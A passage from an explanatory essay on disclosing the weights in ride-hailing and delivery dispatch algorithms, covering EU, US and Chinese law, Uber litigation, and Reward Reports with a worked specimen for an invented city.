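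Getting even a vague answer can take years. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, reports that the court gave Uber a month to respond to the drivers' requests or face a penalty. In October 2023, a lower court found that Uber had not complied with one of the April rulings, which concerned automated dismissals. The drivers' union ADCU put the penalties at €584,000. Uber's 2026 privacy notice still lists factors without their weights, though the company may have told the drivers in the case more.

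Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France until 2019, asked the company for all the data it held on him. He told Swissinfo that Uber refused his requests or met them only in part (*‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*).

Regulators can apply more pressure. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, its French counterpart. That is about 1,400 times the penalty in the dismissals case. The decision concerned closed accounts and the failure to inform drivers adequately, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It did not concern how Uber sets drivers' pay. Uber plans to appeal. It calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute decisions, according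 to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026). The French complaint behind the case dates from 2020, so drivers waited six years for a decision that may still change.

### A phone contract and the missing formula

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on the same right in a credit case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, on 27 February 2025. A customer in Austria had sought a mobile phone contract, and the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet gave them a negative score without properly explaining it. The court held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

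According to the law firm article on Mondaq, companies cannot satisfy this duty by handing over a complicated formula, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested instead telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

Telling a driver what would have changed a decision could reveal how much weight the software gives one factor relative to another. Suppose a driver asks why a job went to someone else, and the platform answers that being two minutes closer or having an acceptance rate ten percentage points higher would have been just enough to win it. If the software simply adds up weighted factors, the driver can work out, without seeing the formula, that ten points of acceptance are worth two minutes of driving, or 12 seconds per point.

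But the platform might report only one of the changes, or round them. It could tell the driver "You were too far away", which is true in this example, without disclosing anything about acceptance rates. The judgment leaves companies some choice over how to explain a decision, so drivers may have to go back to court to get an answer precise enough to use.

The right also concerns how software uses a person's own data. A driver's location and acceptance rate clearly count as the driver's data. The weight given to the platform's margin, or to the wait of a passenger across town, is not obviously about the driver, even though it may decide whether the driver gets the job. A company could plausibly argue that it can explain how it weighs the driver's data without disclosing the other weights. The court in the credit case did not have to settle this, because a credit score doesn't depend on pairing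 hundreds of people at once.

### The claim over Uber's pay system

On 2 September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam that seeks more than an explanation. The organisation is connected to the group that gathered the British data for the Oxford study. The claim covers drivers in Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026). Press reports that month put the number of drivers it could cover at about 241,000, though far fewer may have signed up. The organisation says it represents thousands, according to an AFP report in La Nación, *Conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema*.

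The organisation alleges that Uber's pay and matching systems make automated decisions that break Article 22. It also alleges that Uber unlawfully used drivers' past data to train its algorithm and sent their data to the United States without proper safeguards. It wants compensation and an end to the alleged violations. It also wants an order for Uber to show how it calculates pay, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

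The claimants commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate what drivers had lost:

| | Britain, since 2021 | Netherlands, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average income lost per year | £5,300 | €7,500 |
| Fall in real hourly pay | £3.44 | €7.15 |

The British hourly figure is close to the £3.14 fall that Binns and colleagues found, but they measure different things. Oxera counts losses from 2021, before Uber introduced separate pricing in London in February 2023, so Oxera's estimate must include the effect of Uber's earlier move to quoting prices in advance. The court will have to decide what drivers would have earned otherwise, which is difficult because the numbers of drivers and passengers also changed.

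A harder legal question is whether the claimants can connect drivers' losses to the way Uber used their data. Data protection law does not forbid low pay. If Uber had kept its old formula and openly cut the rate per mile, drivers could have lost just as much without any automated decision to challenge. The claimants say that Uber trained its software on drivers' histories to allocate work and set pay in a way that maximises its profit. Evidence for that would probably have to come from inside Uber, so the claim for money may depend on what Uber has to disclose.

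Drivers pay nothing to join. A litigation funder, Innsworth Capital, covers the costs and may take up to 25 per cent of a driver's compensation if it can't recover its fee from Uber. Under Dutch law, the court must first decide whether the organisation can represent the drivers, so a ruling on pay may be a long way off.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses the weights more directly. Article 9 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters their automated systems use and "the relative importance of those main parameters", including how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences decisions. These duties apply whether a system makes a decision alone or supports a human who makes it, so a platform cannot avoid them by adding a human reviewer.

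Platforms must give a courier concise information by the first working day, and the courier can ask for more. They must give workers' representatives comprehensive information about all the relevant systems, including before making changes that affect working conditions. National authorities can ask for the same comprehensive information.

Telling representatives about changes in advance could reveal those that no single worker would notice. Suppose a platform lowers the weight on driver pay every month, so that offers fall by 1 per cent each month. After a year, a driver who used to earn $1,000 a week would earn $886 for the same work, although each month's offers looked little worse than the last. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem for freelancers who slowly become less visible in search results, with no single decision to challenge.

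The directive doesn't specify how precise "relative importance" has to be. A percentage without units would leave the same gap as in the earlier example. It is also unclear whether a platform such as Uber, which retrains its software every week, would have to announce each new version. The platform could argue that only a change in the objective has to be announced, and a union could reply that a retrained value function can also change who gets the work.

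Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and have a person review it. The platform must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Article 11, which contains the right to a review, does not cover people who count as business users of the platform. According to Wang, they must rely on a separate EU regulation that requires platforms to explain their main ranking parameters and handle complaints.

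Representatives may also choose an expert to help them examine a system the platform must consult them about. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable costs. This could make disclosure much more useful, because a union can do little with a list of parameters if it can't test what they do. But the consultation rights belong to employees, and many platforms treat couriers as self-employed. The directive tries to fix this by presuming that workers are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise.

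For now, most European workers can't use these rights. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász (2026), who cites a survey by EUobserver. Writing the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three, without Lithuania, and found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive binds governments, so a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private platform until Germany passes a law. The EU's court can fine governments for the delay, as it fined Germany €34 million over a late law on whistle-blowers.

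Spain isn't one of the four, but it has had a narrower rule since 2021. Companies there must tell works councils the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The law does not mention the parameters' relative importance. A works council could argue that a weight is part of an instruction, because software can't minimise both delivery time and courier time without a weight for each. A company could answer that naming the two goals is enough. The directive's wording should make it easier for the works council to win that argument.

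### American receipts

A Colorado law passed in 2024 requires ride-hailing platforms to disclose the financial outcome of each trip, meaning what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Drivers can therefore check the platform's share without a lawsuit or a data-donation tool. This matters because the Colorado drivers in the study by Calacci and colleagues greatly overestimated Uber's share.

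A receipt still can't show which trip the software could have assigned the driver instead. In the earlier example, a driver sent on Trip X would see how the $40 fare was divided, but not that Trip Y would have paid the driver $6 more.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act (2025) requires businesses that use an algorithm to set prices based on a customer's personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." If one passenger is quoted $20 and another $28 because of their data, both see the same notice, and neither can tell which data affected the price or by how much.

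The law also exempts location data that a ride-hailing company uses only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration. This exemption is sensible, because otherwise every fare would carry the warning and passengers would soon ignore it. The law is about customers' prices, so it gives drivers no right to know whether an algorithm used their data to set their pay.

### China and the new global treaty

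China regulates what algorithms do as well as what companies disclose about them. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms that manage workers to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, working time, rewards and penalties. Companies must also tell users the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms. Some must file details with the internet regulator, so it can know more about the algorithms than couriers do.

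In November 2024 the Chinese authorities began a campaign in which they told platforms to publish in detail their rules for estimating delivery times, calculating fees and planning routes. How much this helps couriers depends on whether the published rules contain numbers. Meituan had earlier explained that it takes the longest of four time estimates and adds a buffer, but a courier who doesn't know whether the buffer is two minutes or ten can't check whether it allows enough time for a slow lift.

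The International Labour Organization's Convention 193 would require some disclosure in countries that now require none, though it does not explicitly mention weights. No country had ratified it by early November, according to Wang, so it doesn't yet bind any government.

| Rule | Inputs | Weights | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Amsterdam court applied it | Yes | At an aggregate level | The person's own data |
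| Platform Work Directive | Main parameters | Relative importance | Reasons for certain decisions |
| Spain's 2021 law | Parameters and rules | Arguable | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law | No | No | Fare and driver pay for each trip |
| New York's pricing act | Only that the algorithm used personal data | No | No |
| China's 2022 rules | Basic principles | Not explicitly | No |
| ILO Convention 193 | Use and effects of automated systems | Not explicitly | Reasons for certain decisions |

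### Would disclosure expose trade secrets?

Uber and Ola told the Amsterdam court that answering the drivers could damage their trade secrets. According to Metikoš, the court replied that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could explain part of how their algorithms work and still protect the rest.

Under the ruling in the Austrian credit case, a company also doesn't make the final decision when it claims that information is a trade secret. A court or authority can examine the information and balance the company's interests against the person's, according to the law firm Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*. The case also led to a finding that an Austrian provision restricting access to protect business secrets conflicted with EU law, according to datenschutz notizen.

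Companies have reason to keep their current weights for a city secret. The weights may be the result of years of expensive experiments, and a rival that copied them would save that money. The general form of an objective is harder to defend as a secret, because Lyft has published its matching formula, DiDi has published weights from its simulator, and Italy's data protection authority has published the percentages in Foodinho's courier score. A platform could reduce the risk of copying by publishing rounded exchange rates and showing the exact ones in confidence to a regulator or a union's expert.

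### Would workers game the system?

Platforms also worry that people who know the rules will exploit them. EU law partly accommodates this concern. Wang notes that the regulation for business users does not require platforms to disclose details that would let people manipulate rankings.

The objection is strongest for fraud detection. If a platform closes accounts that score above 0.8 for suspected fraud, someone who knows exactly what goes into the score can stay at 0.79. Even so, the Amsterdam court ordered both companies to disclose information about drivers' fraud scores. It rejected the argument that this would undermine the platforms' security, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. (Despite the headline, the case was about access to data.)

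For many other factors, the platform wants workers to change their behaviour in response to a known rule. A courier who learned that Foodinho rewarded work on weekend evenings could work more of them. Problems arise when the measure differs from the goal. If a platform rewarded drivers for accepting jobs but ignored cancellations, drivers could accept every job and cancel the bad ones. The platform could fix that by counting cancellations, which would work whether or not the rule was secret.

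Individual drivers also can't game the weight an algorithm puts on something they don't control, such as the platform's margin or a passenger's wait. Groups of drivers might have more influence, because if they knew exactly how a shortage raised the price, they could log off together to create one. That is a reason to be careful about publishing the details of surge pricing, but a much weaker reason to hide how much weight a minute of waiting gets relative to a dollar of driver pay.

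### Is the software too complicated to explain?

Some dispatch systems, such as Uber's neural network, have no single fixed weight to disclose. A company could fairly say that any short explanation of such a system would be incomplete.

The credit ruling weakens this objection, since a company must give an understandable explanation even when the formula isn't understandable. Engineers can produce one without simplifying the software by changing one input, running the same decision again and seeing whether the result changes. If moving a driver two minutes closer wins the job and moving them one minute closer doesn't, the company can accurately tell the driver that being two minutes closer would have won it, however complicated the network is.

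Batch matching makes this more work. Moving one driver may change the best pairing for a dozen others, so the company has to save everything the software considered in that batch: the open requests, the free drivers, the network version and the settings. At one batch every two seconds, each area produces 43,200 batches a day. Saving all of them for years would be expensive and would threaten privacy by creating a detailed record of where drivers and passengers had been. A platform could keep every batch for a few weeks, long enough for drivers to ask questions, and keep a random sample for longer so that outsiders could check whether the weights had changed.

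## What would a readable record of the weights contain?

The most detailed proposal for what a platform should disclose about its weights is the Reward Report, a public document in which designers record what a learning system maximises, why they chose that goal and how the system changes after launch. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues proposed it in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper for the University of California, Berkeley.

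Reward Reports build on two earlier kinds of document. A datasheet describes a set of data, and a model card describes a trained model, including its intended use and accuracy. A model card works well for software that detects smiles in photographs, because one round of tests covers most of what you need to know. Dispatch software is harder to document because it changes the behavior it learns from. If it sends fewer drivers to a suburb, people there may stop requesting rides, and the next version will learn that the suburb has little demand. A Reward Report therefore covers the objective as well as the software, and designers keep adding to it after launch.

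### Six parts and four examples

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a template.

| Part | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when this objective applies and whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | The goal, what the reward counts, what they monitor but leave out of the reward, and known failures |
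| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, whether it explains its decisions and how people can contest them |
| Implementation | How they built and scaled the reward, how they measure each quantity and how often they retrain |
| Evaluation | Test results, and how well the tests predict what happens in real use |
| System maintenance | When they will next update the report, what triggers an earlier review, and a log of changes |

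The second part would have been useful at Lyft, where the software learns from driver earnings but the published test results don't include them. Anyone filling in the template would have had to list what the software learns from and what the test results report, and explain the difference.

The paper includes four worked examples. One covers MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a university, which ranks films by this score:

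$$0.9\times\text{rank by predicted rating}+0.1\times\text{rank by recent popularity}$$

The ranks for predicted rating and popularity both run from 0 to 1. The site has about 30,000 films, so going from least to most popular counts as much as climbing about 3,300 places in predicted rating. Readers of the report can see both the weight given to popularity and that it was introduced in version 4.0, in 2014.

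Another example is hypothetical software that smooths traffic at a motorway exit in California by advising self-driving cars how fast to go. Its reward includes a penalty, with a weight of 0.1, for cars that follow less than a second behind the vehicle in front. In ordinary units, a car that is half a second too close reduces the reward as much as traffic moving 0.18 km/h away from its target speed. A safety official might well object to that trade-off, but would have had little reason to object if shown only the weight of 0.1.

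The imaginary change log for this system best shows what a Reward Report could do. In April, officials notice that the software is slowing diesel vehicles near the exit and start monitoring this. In May, fewer diesel vehicles use the exit. In June, residents of a nearby city complain about noisy lorries on their streets. Officials check the log, connect the complaints to the drop in diesel traffic at the exit, and set up a task force. Without the earlier entries, the complaints would have looked like a separate problem.

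The other two examples cover real systems and have gaps. Meta's staff helped with the report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot, but the report lacks a retraining schedule and its measurement section is blank. In the report on MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing software, the entry on engineering tricks is "Not documented." Outsiders can fill in a template only with what the company has told them.

No ride-hailing or delivery platform appears to have published a Reward Report. On the project's undated website, Reward Reports, the researchers name no company that has adopted the idea and write that many questions remain about how it applies to different systems. Others have since proposed similar documents. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) suggests an "evidence card" that lists every part of the reward, its scale and who helped choose it. *Deep Reinforcement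 Learning* (2026) suggests a "policy card" that also covers how a system should fail safely.

### A specimen for an invented city

Suppose a platform's dispatch software scores each possible pairing of driver and passenger like this:

$$\text{margin}+0.5\,(\text{driver's pay}+\text{change in later earnings})-0.25\,(\text{wait})+0.05\,(\text{standby})$$

A short record for this system might contain the entries below, with money in dollars and time in minutes. The change in later earnings comes from a value function, and standby is how long the driver has been waiting for a job.

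| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match drivers with passengers, balancing waits, driver pay and the platform's income |
| Reward in learning | Driver's pay from each trip in dollars, before car costs; zero while idle |
| Weight on driver pay | $1 for the driver counts as much as 50 cents for the platform |
| Weight on waiting | One minute of a passenger's wait cancels out 50 cents of driver pay |
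| Weight on standby | Ten minutes of a driver's standby time offset two minutes of a passenger's wait |
| Hard limits | No pickup over 15 minutes; no offers after 12 hours of driving in a day |
| Not measured | Crashes, fuel, and people who gave up before requesting a ride |
| Approved by | The head of dispatch, on 20 June. The drivers' association wanted a higher weight on standby |
| Change log | 1 July: retrained the value function. Estimated loss of later earnings after a drop-off in the eastern suburbs rose from $3 to $9. Weights unchanged |
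| Review triggers | Hourly pay falls by 4% in a quarter for any group of drivers; over 10% of requests in any neighbourhood find no driver; a serious injury; a petition from 500 drivers |

The record would also need results by group:

| Group | Measure | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers working 30 hours a week or more | Pay per logged-in hour | $21.00 | $20.10 |
| Drivers working fewer than 30 hours | Pay per logged-in hour | $22.40 | $23.30 |
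| Passengers in the centre | Average wait | 4.0 min | 3.7 min |
| Passengers in the eastern suburbs | Average wait | 8.0 min | 9.5 min |
| Passengers in the centre | Requests with no driver | 3% | 3% |
| Passengers in the eastern suburbs | Requests with no driver | 8% | 12% |

If the two groups of drivers log the same total hours, average pay stays at $21.70. If the centre has five rides for every one in the suburbs, the average wait stays at 4.7 minutes. A platform that published only these two averages would report no change, although full-time drivers lost 90 cents an hour and suburban passengers waited a minute and a half longer. The fall in full-time drivers' pay and the 12 per cent of suburban requests that find no driver are each large enough to trigger a review.

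### What the weights leave out

The weights did not change on 1 July, but retraining the value function raised the estimated loss in a driver's later earnings from an eastern drop-off by $6. At a weight of 0.5 per dollar, that lowers the trip's score by three points, the same as adding 12 minutes of waiting. An eastern trip now scores the same as an otherwise identical trip with no loss in later earnings but an 18-minute longer wait. Before July, the difference was six minutes.

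The new estimate may be accurate, because drivers may struggle to find work there. But someone who had only the list of weights would not know that the estimate had changed. The platform could fix this by publishing the learned values for a dozen typical places whenever one changes by more than, say, a dollar. With that threshold, a platform that retrains every week would not have to write an entry when the values had barely changed.

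Rescaling causes a similar problem, since the same weight can represent a different number of dollars once fares vary more. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey on chatbots, treats the method of rescaling as part of the reward and recommends recording each version of it. For dispatch, the simplest answer is to recalculate the exchange rates whenever the scaling changes.

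### What if a weight were 10 per cent higher?

Drivers can't tell how much money is at stake from an exchange rate alone, even a clear one. A platform could work this out by rerunning a saved week of requests with one weight raised by 10 per cent, and then publish what each group gained or lost.

In a small test with the specimen's weights, the software makes four choices between a faster pickup and better pay for the driver, with everything else equal.

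| Choice | Faster pickup saves | Faster pickup costs the driver | Current pick | Weight on waiting up 10% | Weight on pay up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 min | $2.10 | Better pay | Faster pickup | Better pay |
| 2 | 6 min | $5.00 | Better pay | Better pay | Better pay |
| 3 | 5 min | $1.00 | Faster pickup | Faster pickup | Faster pickup |
| 4 | 3 min | $1.45 | Faster pickup | Faster pickup | Better pay |

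Raising the weight on waiting time shortens passengers' waits by four minutes and reduces drivers' pay by $2.10. If the weight on pay is raised instead, drivers earn $1.45 more and passengers wait three minutes longer. A union could use figures like these to decide which weight to contest.

A platform that picked its own step size for this test could make an important weight look as if it had little effect. A 3 per cent rise in either weight would have changed none of the four choices, and Choice 2 changes only when the weight on waiting rises by more than two-thirds. The table should therefore include cuts as well as rises, and at least one large change.

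Reruns also assume people behave as they did before. On the invented platform in the pricing section, raising the weight on driver pay from 0.25 to 0.275 increases total driver pay by 7 per cent and cuts the platform's margin by about 4 per cent. But better pay attracts more drivers, so each driver's hourly gain could shrink within weeks, as happened after Uber's fare rises. The platform should label the table as a short-run estimate and add the actual results later.

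### The versions that lost

Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to list the rewards they considered and rejected. DiDi's paper shows how useful this can be, because it includes simulation results for the company's previous learning system, which produced higher driver income in one city.

A company could easily abuse this entry by listing only bad alternatives. Suppose the invented platform chose a version with an average wait of 4.7 minutes and pay of $21.70 an hour, and listed only one rejected version, which had longer waits and lower pay. Readers would learn nothing from that, because anyone would have rejected it. If the platform had also tested a version with a wait of 4.9 minutes and pay of $22.60, leaving it out would hide the real decision, which was to pay drivers 90 cents an hour less to save passengers an average of 12 seconds. A better rule would require the platform to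 list every version that reached a live test. It already has those results, and far fewer versions are tested live than proposed.

### Letting the affected people choose

So far the platform still picks the weights. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried letting the people affected choose them. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Staff decided where each donation went, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations.

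The researchers recruited staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and said which should get the food. The pairs differed in travel time, poverty, the time since the last donation and several other factors. Software turned each person's answers into a set of weights. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished all the sessions, ten preferred the weights learned from their answers and five preferred the rule they had written.

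For every new donation, each person's model ranks all possible recipients. An organisation gets more points the higher it ranks. The one with the most points comes top of a list, from which a member of staff makes the final choice. On average, participants gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 past donations:

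| | Staff decisions | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The food went to more organisations and to poorer areas without longer drives. Staff had been overloaded and tended to pick recipients they remembered, so there was much to improve. A platform that has spent years tuning its dispatch software would probably find fewer gains that leave nobody worse off. The test also couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

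Several volunteers gave the recipients' needs as much weight as short drives, although staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. People's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. One member of staff favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule, but favoured short drives when she compared pairs. A platform that surveyed its drivers could therefore get the answer it wanted by choosing the right kind of question.

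Voting shares are a second set of weights. Three staff members split 46 per cent of the votes, so each one's vote counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. The people who ate the food had no vote, although the researchers had consulted some of them in earlier work. On a ride-hailing platform, drivers, passengers and shareholders would have more money at stake, and they could argue as bitterly about voting shares as about the weights.

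### Bargaining and ownership

A union can negotiate over an algorithm without asking every driver to compare pairs. In 2021, for example, the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with two Spanish unions that gave workers' representatives a right to information about its algorithms.

Information helps a union work out what to ask for, but bargaining over a single weight could be a mistake. Suppose the union in the invented city gets the weight on driver pay raised from 0.5 to 0.55. The platform could cut pay on every trip by 5 per cent the next day without breaking its promise. Minimum pay per logged-in hour is harder to get around, though the platform might respond by letting fewer drivers log in. The union would probably want to negotiate both together.

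Drivers could also own the platform, as they do at the Drivers Cooperative, which launched in New York in 2021. That would settle how drivers and the company split the fare, but not the conflicts between drivers and passengers. Suppose drivers owned the invented platform in the pricing section, had no running costs and wanted the highest total income. They would charge passengers the same $26.67 as a company that maximised its margin. Because drivers would get the whole fare instead of half, more of them would accept each job, and twice as many quotes would end in a trip.

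Driver-owners would also need a readable record, because they may disagree with one another. Full-time members might want to limit how many people can join, while someone who drives only on Saturday nights might want to give standby no weight.

### Would anyone read it?

Most drivers won't read a long document between trips. Environmental impact statements, which US agencies must prepare before major projects, are a discouraging precedent. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, cite one from 2020 that drew about 59,000 comments, and argue that agencies rarely have enough staff to deal with that many.

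But a record can be useful even if very few people read it. One union expert or journalist who notices the $9 estimate for the eastern suburbs can tell everyone else. Review triggers can work without drivers reading anything, provided someone independent checks the numbers. The platform could also build the record into a calculator, like the one New York's taxi commission offers for minimum pay, so a driver could enter two jobs and see which one the software would favour.

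### Can the company be trusted to write it?

Mehta and colleagues, one of whom is a creator of Reward Reports, argue that environmental impact statements came to justify projects instead of holding anyone to account. They describe similar problems with newer documents about algorithms. Canada's assessment form includes yes-or-no questions with no room to explain the answer. In China, two researchers examined the social media company Weibo's disclosures about its trending list and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what the company disclosed.

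Platforms have the same incentive to be vague, so the record should consist mostly of things an auditor can check. If the platform saves its batches, the auditor can run a random sample through the published formula and check whether it produces the same pairings. If the software departs from the formula in 1 per cent of batches, an auditor who reruns 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one discrepancy. The platform could still tamper with the saved data, but drivers have their own records of the offers they received, and any mismatch would be strong evidence of tampering.

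Mehta and colleagues also criticise Reward Reports for not tracking a system's performance continuously. They propose adding standard measures and user feedback. For a dispatcher, that could mean publishing the results table automatically every month, so that nobody at the company can choose when to release it.

### What if nobody has to act on it?

The most serious doubt about disclosure is that a driver who learns that a minute of a passenger's wait outweighs 49 cents of her pay still can't change that weighting. Dubal doubts disclosure for the same reason. Similarly, US agencies had to respond to every comment on an environmental impact statement, but they didn't have to make the requested changes.

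A record makes existing power easier to use. Unions know what to demand, regulators know where to look, and a rival platform can advertise a better rate for standby. A record may not help drivers much if they have no union, no interested regulator and no other app to switch to.

The best reply is to attach consequences to the record. The template allows for a group with the power to demand an audit, and in the motorway example two city governments can contest the system's performance every six weeks. A regulator or a collective agreement could go further and require the platform to restore the previous version when a trigger is met, unless drivers' representatives agree to keep the new one. In the invented city, the old value function would return in October. That might shorten waits in the eastern suburbs, but passengers in the centre could lose the 18 seconds they had gained, so they would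 also have good reason to want a say.
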